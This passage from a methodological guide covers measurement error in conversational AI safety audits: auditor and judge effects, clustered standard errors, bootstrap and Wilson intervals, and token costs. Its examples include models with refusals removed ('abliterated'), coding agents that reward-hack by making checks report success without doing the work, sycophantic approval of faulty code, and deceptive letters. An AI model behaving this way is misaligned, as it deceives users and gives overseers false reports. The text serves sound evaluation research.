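The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each came in a normal version and an "abliterated" one, edited to remove its tendency to refuse. The auditors and judges were normal models of the same three sizes, plus one with 122 billion parameters. Neither the auditor nor the judge could be smaller than the target, which left 58 combinations of target, auditor and judge. Each combination covered eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, with ten reruns. The judge rated every conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the program rescaled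 the average to 0–100, so a higher score means a safer model.

The first check was whether the scores separate normal models from abliterated ones. With the two larger auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of a normal model had a 0.89 to 1.00 probability of scoring higher than a run of its abliterated version, depending on the combination.

The second check was whether the target accounts for more of the variation than the auditor or the judge. Gautam and colleagues used partial eta-squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

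partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(residual))

SS stands for a sum of squared differences. Each factor has its own denominator, so the values needn't add up to 1.

| Targets included | Target | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Abliterated only | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Normal only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Rearranging the formula gives rough shares of the total variation. Across all six targets, about 38% came from the target, 14% from the auditor, 12% from the judge and 36% from none of them alone. The target was the largest factor in every version. But half of these models had had their refusals deliberately removed, and an agency choosing between ordinary models won't see such large differences. Among the ordinary models, the target accounted for about 50% of the variation and the auditor and judge together for about 41%. The confidence intervals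 for target (0.81 to 0.90) and auditor (0.65 to 0.81) just overlap.

The analysis also has no interaction terms, so if an auditor is harder on one target than another, that effect can't be separated from the rest of the residual. It distorts comparisons between targets, whereas an auditor that is equally hard on every target only adds to the auditor's 0.28.

Gautam and colleagues used the same eight scenarios throughout this analysis, because estimating the effect of the scenario set would have taken many more sets and runs. Another of their experiments suggests that this effect can be very large. They gave Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 models four Norwegian scenario sets and three English ones, with the same judge. The Qwen models scored 21 to 45 points higher on the English sets, while the Gemma models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the Norwegian ones. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored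 the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by 4 points in Norwegian (42 to 38) and by 55 in English (79 to 24). The sets also differ in subject, so language may not be the only cause. The finding that the target matters most holds only for the eight scenarios in the analysis.

### Ten reruns compared with themselves

For SimpleAudit's third check, Gautam and colleagues drew subsets of one to nine runs from their ten repeated runs and measured how far each subset's score for a scenario was from the score for all ten. For the normal models, the average distance fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. They concluded that scores settle to within about one point by the tenth run.

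Most of that fall is arithmetic. Nine of the ten runs are also in the reference, so the two averages can differ only because of the one run left out. If that run scored x and the average of all ten is m, then:

average of the other nine − m = (10m − x)/9 − m = (m − x)/9

The distance for nine runs is therefore always one-ninth of the distance for a single run, which here is 8.3/9, or about 0.9. The distance would fall by the same proportion if the data were ten times as noisy, and with all ten runs it is zero by definition.

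If the reruns are independent and roughly normally distributed, the ten-run average for one scenario lies about a third of the 8.3-point distance, or 2.8 points, from the value that endless reruns would give. Averaging over eight scenarios would reduce this error to about 1 point if their errors are independent. Ten runs may well be enough for the overall score, but the curve doesn't show that.

A later comparison gives a more direct estimate. On the full set of 36 scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis, a Norwegian-language model, scored 43.7, and the Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 37.6. The standard deviations across ten runs were 5.0 and 4.9, so the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2, counting only variation between reruns.

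### The same checks applied to Petri

Gautam and colleagues also ran Petri 2.0 on the same scenarios, again with ten reruns. Of its 38 scoring dimensions, 13 never registered anything, and only 14 varied with the target's safety training or size.

The dimension "concerning" passed all three checks. It separated normal from abliterated models almost perfectly. Among normal models, partial eta-squared was 0.81 for the target and 0.16 or less for the auditor and judge. When all targets were analyzed together, the target's value was only 0.20. That is strangely low given how well the dimension separated the two kinds of model, but it would make sense if the combined analysis counted only a model's size as the target.

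Two other dimensions failed in different ways. "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mainly on the target but couldn't reliably tell normal models from abliterated ones, so it probably reflects how capable a model is. For "admirable", the judge had a partial eta-squared of 0.26 and the target 0.20, so a ranking of models on this dimension could reflect the choice of judge as much as the models themselves. A researcher therefore has to run these checks on each Petri dimension separately. The result of the stability check also falls by construction for Petri, as it does for SimpleAudit.

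### Why mid-range scenarios vary most

Gupta and colleagues repeated Bloom's measurements by running three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The suites mostly gave similar elicitation rates. If the true rate is 50%, the rate from 100 independent conversations has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points by chance alone. Three suites are also too few to estimate the spread between suites well. Claude Opus 4.1 was both auditor and judge in all of them, so their agreement is not evidence about the size of V(ta) or V(tj).

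They then ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied most between reruns in scenarios with a middling average, and little in those with a very high or very low one. Five slightly altered versions of the same scenario showed the same pattern.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. If a conversation shows the behaviour with probability p, and the result counts as 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the variance is:

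p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a binary score is 1 with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. On a 1-to-10 scale with a long-run average of m, the variance can't exceed (m − 1)(10 − m), which is 20.25 for an average of 5.5 and 8 for an average of 2. Scores therefore have little room to vary in scenarios where the average is near either end of the scale.

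The limit doesn't force mid-range scenarios to vary, though. A target that scored 5 every time would have a middling average and no variance. Gupta and colleagues' result means many middling averages came from a mix of clearly high and clearly low scores. In Tom's case, the target sometimes writes the misleading letter and sometimes refuses, but rarely does something in between.

The same formula separates variation between scenarios from variation within them. If pᵢ is the probability in scenario i and p̄ is the average:

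p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Suppose half of the scenarios have a 0.9 probability of eliciting the behaviour and half have a 0.1 probability. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 lies within scenarios and 0.16 between them. If every scenario had a probability of 0.5, all 0.25 would lie within scenarios. Both sets give an elicitation rate of 50%, but reruns of the second set would vary much more.

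Targets differ most in mid-range scenarios, so dropping these scenarios because they are noisy would be a mistake. Suppose the odds that target B deceives are 1.65 times those of target A in every scenario. Where A deceives 50% of the time, B deceives 62% of the time, a gap of 12 points. Where A deceives 5% of the time, B deceives 8% of the time, a gap of 3 points. The standard deviation of a single conversation is 50 points in the first case and 22 in the second, so the gap is larger relative to the noise in the mid-range scenario.

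### When a different auditor changes the result

An auditor that pushes every target towards the same end of the scale has the same drawback as a scenario that nearly always gets the same result. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, the normal models' scores fell into a narrow band and the differences between them largely disappeared. A strong auditor is good for finding failures, but it can be poor for comparing models if every target fails. A weak auditor has the opposite problem. Gupta and colleagues had four auditors run the same scenarios on a model instructed to become steadily more enthusiastic. The gap between this model's score and the ordinary model's was about 1 point with GPT-5 as the auditor and about 6 points with the others.

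Even the same auditor can give very different results if it has something else to read. In a study from October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant making a project's checks report success without doing the work. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one condition the auditor received only its normal instructions. In the others it could also look through a real codebase, or read a related benchmark's abstract together with transcripts of how the target had behaved on that benchmark. Almost every combination had 20 conversations (one had 18), and the scores below are averages from three judges on a scale from 1 to 10:

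| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Abstract and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target therefore ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, although its own settings never changed. In the second row, the 95% confidence intervals are 1.1 to 2.6 without extra material and 5.0 to 7.1 with the transcripts, so random variation between conversations can't plausibly explain the increase.

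In a follow-up, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, so most of it didn't depend on the auditor learning the target's weak points from the transcripts. The abstract describes ways of cheating on tests, which probably gave the auditor better ideas for scenarios. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's seed instructions for the same behaviour, at least with their own judges. The codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairs. A short addition to the auditor's instructions can matter more than the choice of target, but its effect may not carry over to differently worded seed instructions.

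The three judges agreed moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.63 for complying with harmful requests, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. The same panel scored every condition, so a generally strict or lenient judge can't explain the increase.

The sycophancy results show a clear interaction between target and auditor, meaning that the difference between targets depended on which auditor ran the test. In these tests, the auditor tried to make the target approve a faulty code change. When both auditors had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 6.5 and Grok 2.8 with Grok 4.5 as auditor, a gap of 3.7 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the order reversed, and DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. The reversal itself could be chance, but the 4.6-point difference between the two gaps is too large for that, with a standard error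 of about 1.

Other studies of simulated users vary in how much the choice of model matters:

- *Claw-Eval* (2026) replaced the simulated user and the judge together. With Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 by 65.8% to 60.5%. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, Gemini trailed by 34.2% to 47.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 came first every time, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/38, so its smallest lead of 2.6 points probably represents a single task.
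- In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle a simulated user's emotions, both simulators gave their own model a higher score. The two rankings correlated at 0.93 once those models were left out.
- *TurnFlow* (2026) found much smaller effects. Three different simulators changed each target's pass rate by at most four percentage points on 100 scenarios, and the ranking of the four targets stayed the same.

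In *TurnFlow*, a fixed set of rules decided what the simulated user would do next, and the model playing the user only interpreted the target's reply and wrote the user's message. An auditor in Petri or Bloom makes those decisions itself. This suggests that auditors differ mainly in tactics and much less in wording, although the studies also differ in many other ways.

Checking whether a simulated user seems realistic may not reveal a bias. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of quality checks they tried detected the bias.

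### Inconsistent judges and strict judges

A judge may score the same transcript differently each time. This variation is part of e and averages out over many conversations. A judge may also be consistently stricter than other judges, or consistently more lenient toward one target, and running more conversations won't reduce either bias.

Gupta and colleagues measured how consistent each judge was by having it score the same transcripts five times. Claude models, particularly Claude Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on self-preservation and on reasoning that didn't match the model's answer. These judges are now old, so current ones need their own tests. Researchers should also check that each repeat produces a new judgment. In Anand's study, the service relaying the requests at first returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, which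 made the judges look perfectly consistent.

A judge can give the same verdict repeatedly but explain it differently each time. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges answer the same yes-or-no questions about a text many times. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but for questions that involved counting words, as few as 19% of a judge's explanations gave the same count. The explanation recorded with a single score may therefore change if the judge scores the text again.

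Judges can differ greatly in strictness. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) analysed ten-turn therapy sessions in which a model played the patient. Five judges scored the same transcripts from 1 to 5. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest therapist, averaged 3.4 from Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 from Gemini 3 Flash. For each of the five targets, the variance between judges was larger than that between scenarios or reruns.

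Even so, four of the five judges ranked the targets in the same order. The gaps between targets varied more from judge to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 1.45 points above GPT-5.2, while the other four judges placed it between 0.18 points below and 0.77 above. Zhu and colleagues recommend assigning several judges to the transcripts in rotation. This evens out differences in the judges' average strictness and requires only one judgment per transcript, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

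Judges may disagree most on the cases that matter. Messing used three judges to analyse 141 responses from a safety benchmark, nearly all of them clearly safe. Differences in the judges' average strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. In SimpleAudit, GPT-5 rated some failures as serious, and the smallest judge rated 44% of these as minor or as no failure. The two largest local judges did so for about 10% of them, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged the same transcripts again.

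How much the judge matters depends on the scoring format. Anand found that when six current judges scored each answer separately on a common benchmark, a single judge could reach a ranking coefficient of at most 0.798, no matter how many questions it used. When the judges compared two answers side by side, the limit was 0.986. They favoured whichever answer came first by 8.6 percentage points, so each pair needs judging in both orders. These were short written answers, and long conversations may be harder to compare side by side.

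### What may be compared

Researchers can compare two targets' scores if they tested both with the same scenarios, auditor, judge and settings. The main effects of the scenarios, auditor and judge then cancel, and the difference in scores estimates how the targets differ under that set-up. If the set-ups differ, those main effects remain in the difference, along with the effects of anything else that differs between the set-ups.

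Slater and colleagues' results show how easily comparing scores from different auditors can mislead. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 1.7 for reward hacking. With Grok as the auditor, Grok scored 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.9. DeepSeek didn't score higher than Grok with either auditor. But if one team had published only Grok's 1.7 from the first auditor, and another only DeepSeek's 3.9 from the second, a reader would conclude that DeepSeek cheats more.

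Gautam and colleagues make the same restriction a condition of using SimpleAudit. Users can claim that one target scores higher than another, or fails seriously more often, only if the whole instrument stays fixed. Changing any part of it creates a new instrument, so a target that scores 60 on one instrument isn't necessarily safer than a target that scores 50 on another.

When two targets are compared using one auditor and one judge, the difference in their scores may partly reflect how each target interacts with that auditor or judge. With a single auditor, a researcher can conclude only that "target A misled the employer more often than target B when this auditor played the office manager". To drop the last clause, the researcher needs to show that the difference also appears with a different auditor, which requires new conversations. Testing a different judge costs less, because it can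 score the stored transcripts.

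## How to estimate the uncertainty of a conversational score

Even with the scenarios, auditor and judge fixed, the score varies by chance from one study to the next. The estimate of this variation depends on what counts as one observation. In an interactive probe, each scenario has several conversations, and each conversation has several turns. Five scenarios, each run ten times with 20 turns per conversation, produce 1,000 replies but only 50 conversations. For the same standard deviation, the usual standard error is about 14 times smaller when the 1,000 replies are counted as observations than when the 5 scenarios are.

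### What 20 turns are worth

Suppose a judge scores every reply in the conversation about Tom for dishonesty. Once the target has agreed to hide the dismissal, its next reply will probably score high as well, so it adds little new information. The lag-1 autocorrelation, r, measures this as the correlation between the scores of neighbouring turns. If the correlation fades by the same factor with each further turn, the average of n turns is about as precise as the average of this many independent observations:

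effective n = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

If a conversation has 20 turns and the scores of consecutive turns have a correlation r of 0.8, the effective sample size is 20 × 0.2/1.8, or about 2.2. A researcher who treats the turns as 20 independent observations therefore reports a standard error one-third of the correct size.

Climate researchers have the same problem with daily temperatures. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, give the exact version, of which the formula above is a shortcut for long series:

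effective n = n / [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) rᵏ]

The sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. For the same 20 turns it gives about 2.8 effective observations, so the shortcut exaggerates the loss somewhat in a short conversation. Zwiers and von Storch also found that the usual significance test works as intended only above about 30 effective observations. A single 20-turn conversation is far below that level, where the estimate of r is too noisy and too many differences come out as significant.

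These formulas also show only how precisely the turns measure their own conversation. Another run of Tom's scenario might have settled at a different level, and adding turns to this run would not reveal that. Reducing each conversation to one number and calculating the uncertainty from those numbers is safer. Petri and Bloom already score each conversation as a whole, because their judges read full transcripts.

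### Correlations across turns

Some questions do need turn-level data, such as whether the target's longer replies are also its more dishonest ones. The formula for an average gives the wrong answer here, because the effective number of observations depends on the statistic. For a correlation between two measures x and y, it is approximately:

effective n = n(1 − rₓrᵧ)/(1 + rₓrᵧ)

If either measure is independent from turn to turn, the product is zero and the researcher loses nothing. Problems arise when both measures persist, because they can drift upwards together by chance and stay high for many turns.

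*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) works through an example with two measures taken over 200 turns. Their autocorrelations are 0.8 and 0.33, and the correlation between them is 0.15. An ordinary test gives a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if no real one exists) of 0.034. The two-series formula reduces the 200 turns to about 116 effective observations and raises the p-value to 0.11, so the result is no longer significant. The formula for an average would overcorrect, leaving only 22 effective observations and a p-value of 0.50.

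Schessl then analysed 11,639 pairs of user messages and replies from 202 real conversations between people and chatbots. The study calculated 66 turn-level measures and compared them with three labels from a judge model, one of which marked manipulative replies. The measures' average autocorrelation ranged from −0.393, for a measure of change between turns, to 0.922, for a running total. When Schessl treated every turn as independent, 65 of 113 tests found a significant association after correction for multiple testing. Of those 65, 30 (46.2%) were no longer significant once Schessl allowed for the dependence between turns.

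The two-series formula alone would have passed all 65. The failures came from a further check that resampled whole conversations and so also picked up lasting differences between them. For example, one running total had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across all turns but only 0.024 within conversations. Conversations with high totals tended to contain more manipulative replies, but the total and the label hardly moved together from one turn to the next.

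The 46.2% failure share is weak evidence about other studies, because all the conversations came from four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the data. The share also fell to 36.1% when missing values at the start of conversations were treated differently. An association that fails the stricter test may still be real, because that test has less power. On three public collections of human dialogue, where the labels hardly persisted from turn to turn, the failure shares were 0%, 0% and 5.3%. In a fourth collection, of counselling sessions, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances widened the confidence intervals by a median factor of 1.7.

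A judge can make a behaviour look more persistent than it is. Schessl's judge received its five previous sets of labels when it labelled new turns, so a label could carry over after the behaviour had stopped. Researchers who have a judge score an audit turn by turn face the same risk.

### Clustered standard errors

With one score per conversation, the remaining problem is that reruns of the same scenario resemble each other. Here are invented scores for four scenarios with three reruns each:

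| Scenario | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reference letter | 3, 4, 8 | 5 |
| Used car | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Landlord's statement | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| Insurance claim | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The overall mean is 4. If the 12 scores were independent, its standard error would be 0.74. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for data that come in groups. It can be written as:

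SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σᵢ (sᵢ_c − s̄) )² ]

Here sᵢ_c is the score of rerun i in scenario c, s̄ is the overall mean and n is the number of conversations. The researcher adds up the distances from the mean of 4 within each scenario, which gives 3, −6, 9 and −6. The squares of these sums add up to 162, whose square root is 12.7. Dividing by the 12 conversations gives 1.06. Most distances within a scenario have the same sign here, so they cancel less before the squaring than they would if the reruns had nothing in common.

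Even 1.06 is too low, because the overall mean is calculated from the same four scenarios. Multiplying by √(4/3) corrects for this and gives 1.22. When every scenario has the same number of reruns, it is easier to average the reruns within each scenario and treat the four means as four observations, which gives the same result.

The intraclass correlation links the two standard errors. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a classic formula from survey research called the design effect:

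design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 3 reruns per scenario and an estimated ICC (ρ) of 0.7 for these scores, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 2.4. The 12 conversations therefore give as much information as 5 conversations from separate scenarios (12/2.4 = 5).

How much clustering changes the standard error depends on the data. When Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models, the clustered one was 3.05 times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

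The clusters aren't always obvious. Gupta and colleagues describe a diversity setting in Bloom. When it is set to 0.2, Bloom builds 50 conversations from ten basic scenarios, with five versions of each. A researcher should count these as ten clusters, even though the program lists 50 scenarios.

Some claims concern only the scenarios in the study, for example when a developer checks whether a new version of a model does better on the same four. Only the variation between reruns then counts as error, and the standard error is 0.43. For claims about a new set of similar scenarios, the standard error is 1.22, and 0.74 is not the right figure for either kind of claim.

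### Resampling whole scenarios

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the one the researcher has. To respect the grouping, it must draw whole scenarios:

1. Draw four scenarios at random from the table, allowing repeats. Suppose the draw gives the reference letter, the landlord's statement twice, and the insurance claim.
2. Take all three scores of each: 3, 4, 8; 6, 7, 8; 6, 7, 8; and 1, 2, 3.
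3. Average the 12 scores, which gives 5.25.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and keep every average.
5. Use the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% confidence interval.

There are only 256 ways to draw four scenarios with replacement from the original four, so the bootstrap result can be calculated exactly. The standard error is 1.06, the same as from the uncorrected clustered formula, and the interval runs from 2 to 6. Drawing individual conversations instead would ignore their grouping by scenario and bring the standard error back to about 0.7.

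The same steps work for a median, an elicitation rate or a difference between two targets. For a difference, each draw should use the same scenarios for both targets. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models defend against AI-generated social engineering in live conversations, follows this approach with 20 scenario families and 10,000 draws. It keeps all variants of a family together and uses the same draws for every model. It explains that the intervals describe variation across the families its researchers constructed and don't guarantee anything about real deployments.

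In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations between models, resampling whole pairings of models gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as treating the conversations as independent. That comparison had only five pairings, so even the wider intervals may have been too narrow.

The bootstrap can't show what scores scenarios outside the study would have produced, which is a serious problem when the study has few scenarios. For the four scenarios in the table, a t-interval, which allows for the small number of means, runs from 0.1 to 7.9. That is almost twice as wide as the bootstrap interval of 2 to 6, and its lower end is below the lowest possible score.

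Qiu measured this effect by repeatedly drawing 100 maths problems from different numbers of templates. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Intervals from a bootstrap over templates contained it in 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In a similar test with 40 coding tasks, the intervals contained the true value in 91% of repetitions when the tasks came from eight software projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one, because every bootstrap draw from a single project is the same and the interval has no width.

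To correct this, Qiu takes the ICC from earlier data with more sources and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the same tests with few sources. For an interactive probe, the ICC could come from an earlier audit with similar scenarios. The correction worked less well for the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. An interval for the probability that a target deceives at least once in many tries therefore needs a separate check.

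Rare behaviours can also make bootstrap estimates unstable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, each with 84 replies. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, because some draws contained too few harmful replies for a stable calculation. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of draws, which supports its direction, but 0.025 probably overstates the evidence because 20 items is a small sample for the standard test too.

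### Elicitation rates from small samples

For an elicitation rate p measured over n independent conversations, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points, and less often with smaller samples.

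This happens partly because the formula uses the observed rate to estimate that rate's error. When chance makes the observed rate too low, the interval also becomes too narrow to include the true rate. At an observed rate of 0%, the interval has no width. The bootstrap has the same defect, since resampling 20 zeros can only produce zeros.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising, and uses each candidate rate's own standard error to decide. With z = 1.96, its ends are:

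[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. If k of n conversations show the behaviour, the updated distribution for the rate is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. Common statistical software calculates both.

| Conversations showing the behaviour | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
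|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 of 20 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% | 3% to 30% |
| 20 of 100 | 12% to 28% | 13% to 29% | 13% to 29% |

By 100 conversations the difference is small unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Unfortunately, rates for serious misbehaviour often are.

All three columns assume one conversation per scenario. When each scenario is run several times, Bowyer and colleagues give each scenario its own rate, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution around the overall rate θ. A small d means scenarios differ a lot, and a d of 1 corresponds to an ICC of 0.5. Of the methods they tried on clustered data, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. But they simulated that data from the same model the method assumes, and real scenarios may not follow it as closely.

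### Behaviours that never appeared

Anthropic's first trial of Petri used 111 seed instructions. Suppose a researcher runs one conversation from each and never sees the target forge a document. If the true forgery rate is p per conversation, the probability of seeing no forgeries is (1 − p)¹¹¹. This falls to 5% when p is about 2.7%, so any rate up to that is consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

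Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n conversations without the behaviour, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit here, 3.3%, because it splits its 5% error evenly between the two ends even though the rate can't go below zero.

A rate of 2.7% would mean 27 forgeries in 1,000 similar conversations, so "never observed" is weak reassurance about a model with millions of users. It is weaker still if the 111 conversations were three reruns each of 37 scenarios and reruns of a scenario nearly always agreed, because the limit would then be closer to 3/37, or 8%. The rule also assumes that the judge missed no forgeries.

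### Models for scores from 1 to 10

A judge's scores have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Averaging treats all steps as equal, while an elicitation rate ignores every step except the one at the threshold. Ordinal models avoid both problems by using only the order of the scores. A common one, the cumulative logit model, assumes an underlying level of dishonesty that nine cut points divide into ten scores:

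log odds of a score above k = target effect + scenario effect − cut point k

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The scenario effect accounts for the similarity between reruns of the same scenario.

Suppose that in one scenario, target A scores 4 or more in 50% of conversations and 7 or more in 20%. If target B's odds are twice as high at every cut point, B scores 4 or more in 67% of conversations and 7 or more in 33%. The model estimates this one odds ratio from all the scores, so it usually measures the difference more precisely than comparing elicitation rates does.

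The assumption that the odds change by the same factor at every cut point can fail. Suppose one target scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, and another scores 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The first has fewer scores of at least 3 but more scores of at least 7. No single odds ratio can describe both differences, so a researcher should also compare the targets at each cut point separately.

In a small study, some of the ten scores may never occur, and the researcher may have to merge scores into bands. Merging may lose little information. Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their scores and those of Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. When they grouped the scores into 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, the judge's scores matched theirs most consistently in the lowest and highest bands, so fine distinctions in the middle of the scale were already less reliable.

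### What the error bars show

An unlabelled error bar around the table's mean of 4 could extend 0.43, 0.74 or 1.22 points each way, or be a 95% interval several times as long. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) found that AI companies often leave readers to guess what their error bars show. Anthropic labelled one set of results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving a confidence level. If that bootstrap resampled only the runs within each problem, it corresponds to the 0.43 and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

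Arawjo recommends 95% intervals, because a bar of one standard error each way contains the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers tend to assume it is nearly certain to. With either kind of bar, checking for overlap is a poor way to test whether two scores differ. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, bars of one standard error that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16, and 95% intervals that just touch correspond to about 0.006. To show that two targets differ, a researcher should plot the difference with its own interval.

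In Bloom's published comparison, Gupta and colleagues used error bars to show the standard deviation of the elicitation rates from three 100-conversation suites, not a standard error or confidence interval. The standard deviation describes how much the rate varies from one suite to another. The standard error of the three-suite average is smaller by a factor of √3.

Three values are also too few to estimate a standard deviation. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one, so an error bar of 2 percentage points is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1 to 13 points. The observed value is less than half the true one 22% of the time, so in a comparison of 16 models on four behaviours, we should expect about 14 of the 64 error bars to be less than half their true size.

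The 300 conversations behind each bar contain much more information. If 60 of them showed the behaviour and all came from separate scenarios, the Wilson interval would be 16% to 25%. If some scenarios were close variants, the researcher could resample groups of variants instead.

A useful label might read "95% interval from 10,000 bootstrap draws of 40 whole scenarios, three reruns each, one auditor and one judge". The label gives the number of auditors and judges because the interval doesn't include the error from choosing them.

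## What a conversation costs compared with a questionnaire

Narrowing the error bars requires more conversations, and a conversation costs far more than a questionnaire. Much of the extra cost comes from sending the whole history back to the model at every turn.

### Why the bill grows with the square of the turns

Suppose each of the auditor's messages is u tokens long and each of the target's replies is a tokens long. At turn t, the target reads t messages from the auditor and t − 1 of its own earlier replies. Over n turns, that adds up to:

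tokens read = u × n(n + 1)/2 + a × n(n − 1)/2

If each side writes m tokens per turn, the sum simplifies to mn². Doubling the number of turns therefore doubles the tokens written but quadruples the tokens read.

With 30 turns and 300 tokens per message, the target reads 300 × 30² = 270,000 tokens and writes 9,000. A system message and tool list of 2,000 tokens would add 60,000, because the target rereads them at every turn too.

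A questionnaire of 40 items with 150 tokens each takes about 6,000 tokens if every item starts from an empty conversation. If the items were asked one after another in a single conversation, the model would read 123,000 tokens, because it would reread all the earlier items with each new one.

The auditor uses about as many tokens as the target. It reads 261,000 tokens of conversation, slightly fewer than the target because it has no conversation to read before its first message, plus its own instructions and plans. The judge reads the finished 18,000-token transcript once, along with the rubric and, as Meridian Labs notes for Petri, any abandoned branches.

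Reasoning models write hidden text before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. With 500 tokens of reasoning per reply, the target would write 15,000 extra tokens, more than the replies themselves. If the software sends this reasoning back with later turns, as it does with Claude's thinking blocks, the target also reads 217,500 more tokens. Reasoning can raise a questionnaire's cost by an even larger factor. At 300 tokens before each one-digit answer, the model writes 12,000 tokens, twice as many as the items contain.

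### What caching saves

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If the target doesn't use reasoning, its side of the example costs $1.08 for input and $0.18 for output.

Prompt caching reduces the target's cost. The provider stores its processed version of a request and charges less to reuse it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. On Opus 5.5, storing a token costs 1.25 times the input price, and reusing it costs 0.05 times that price. Each message in the example is stored only once, for a total of 17,700 tokens and $0.09. The other 252,300 tokens are repeats and cost $0.05. The target's total falls from $1.26 to $0.32.

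The table repeats this calculation for four models. The prices for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For Fable 5.2, storage is priced at the usual 1.25 times the input price. All the figures leave out reasoning, which Fable 5.2 always uses, so its real costs would be higher.

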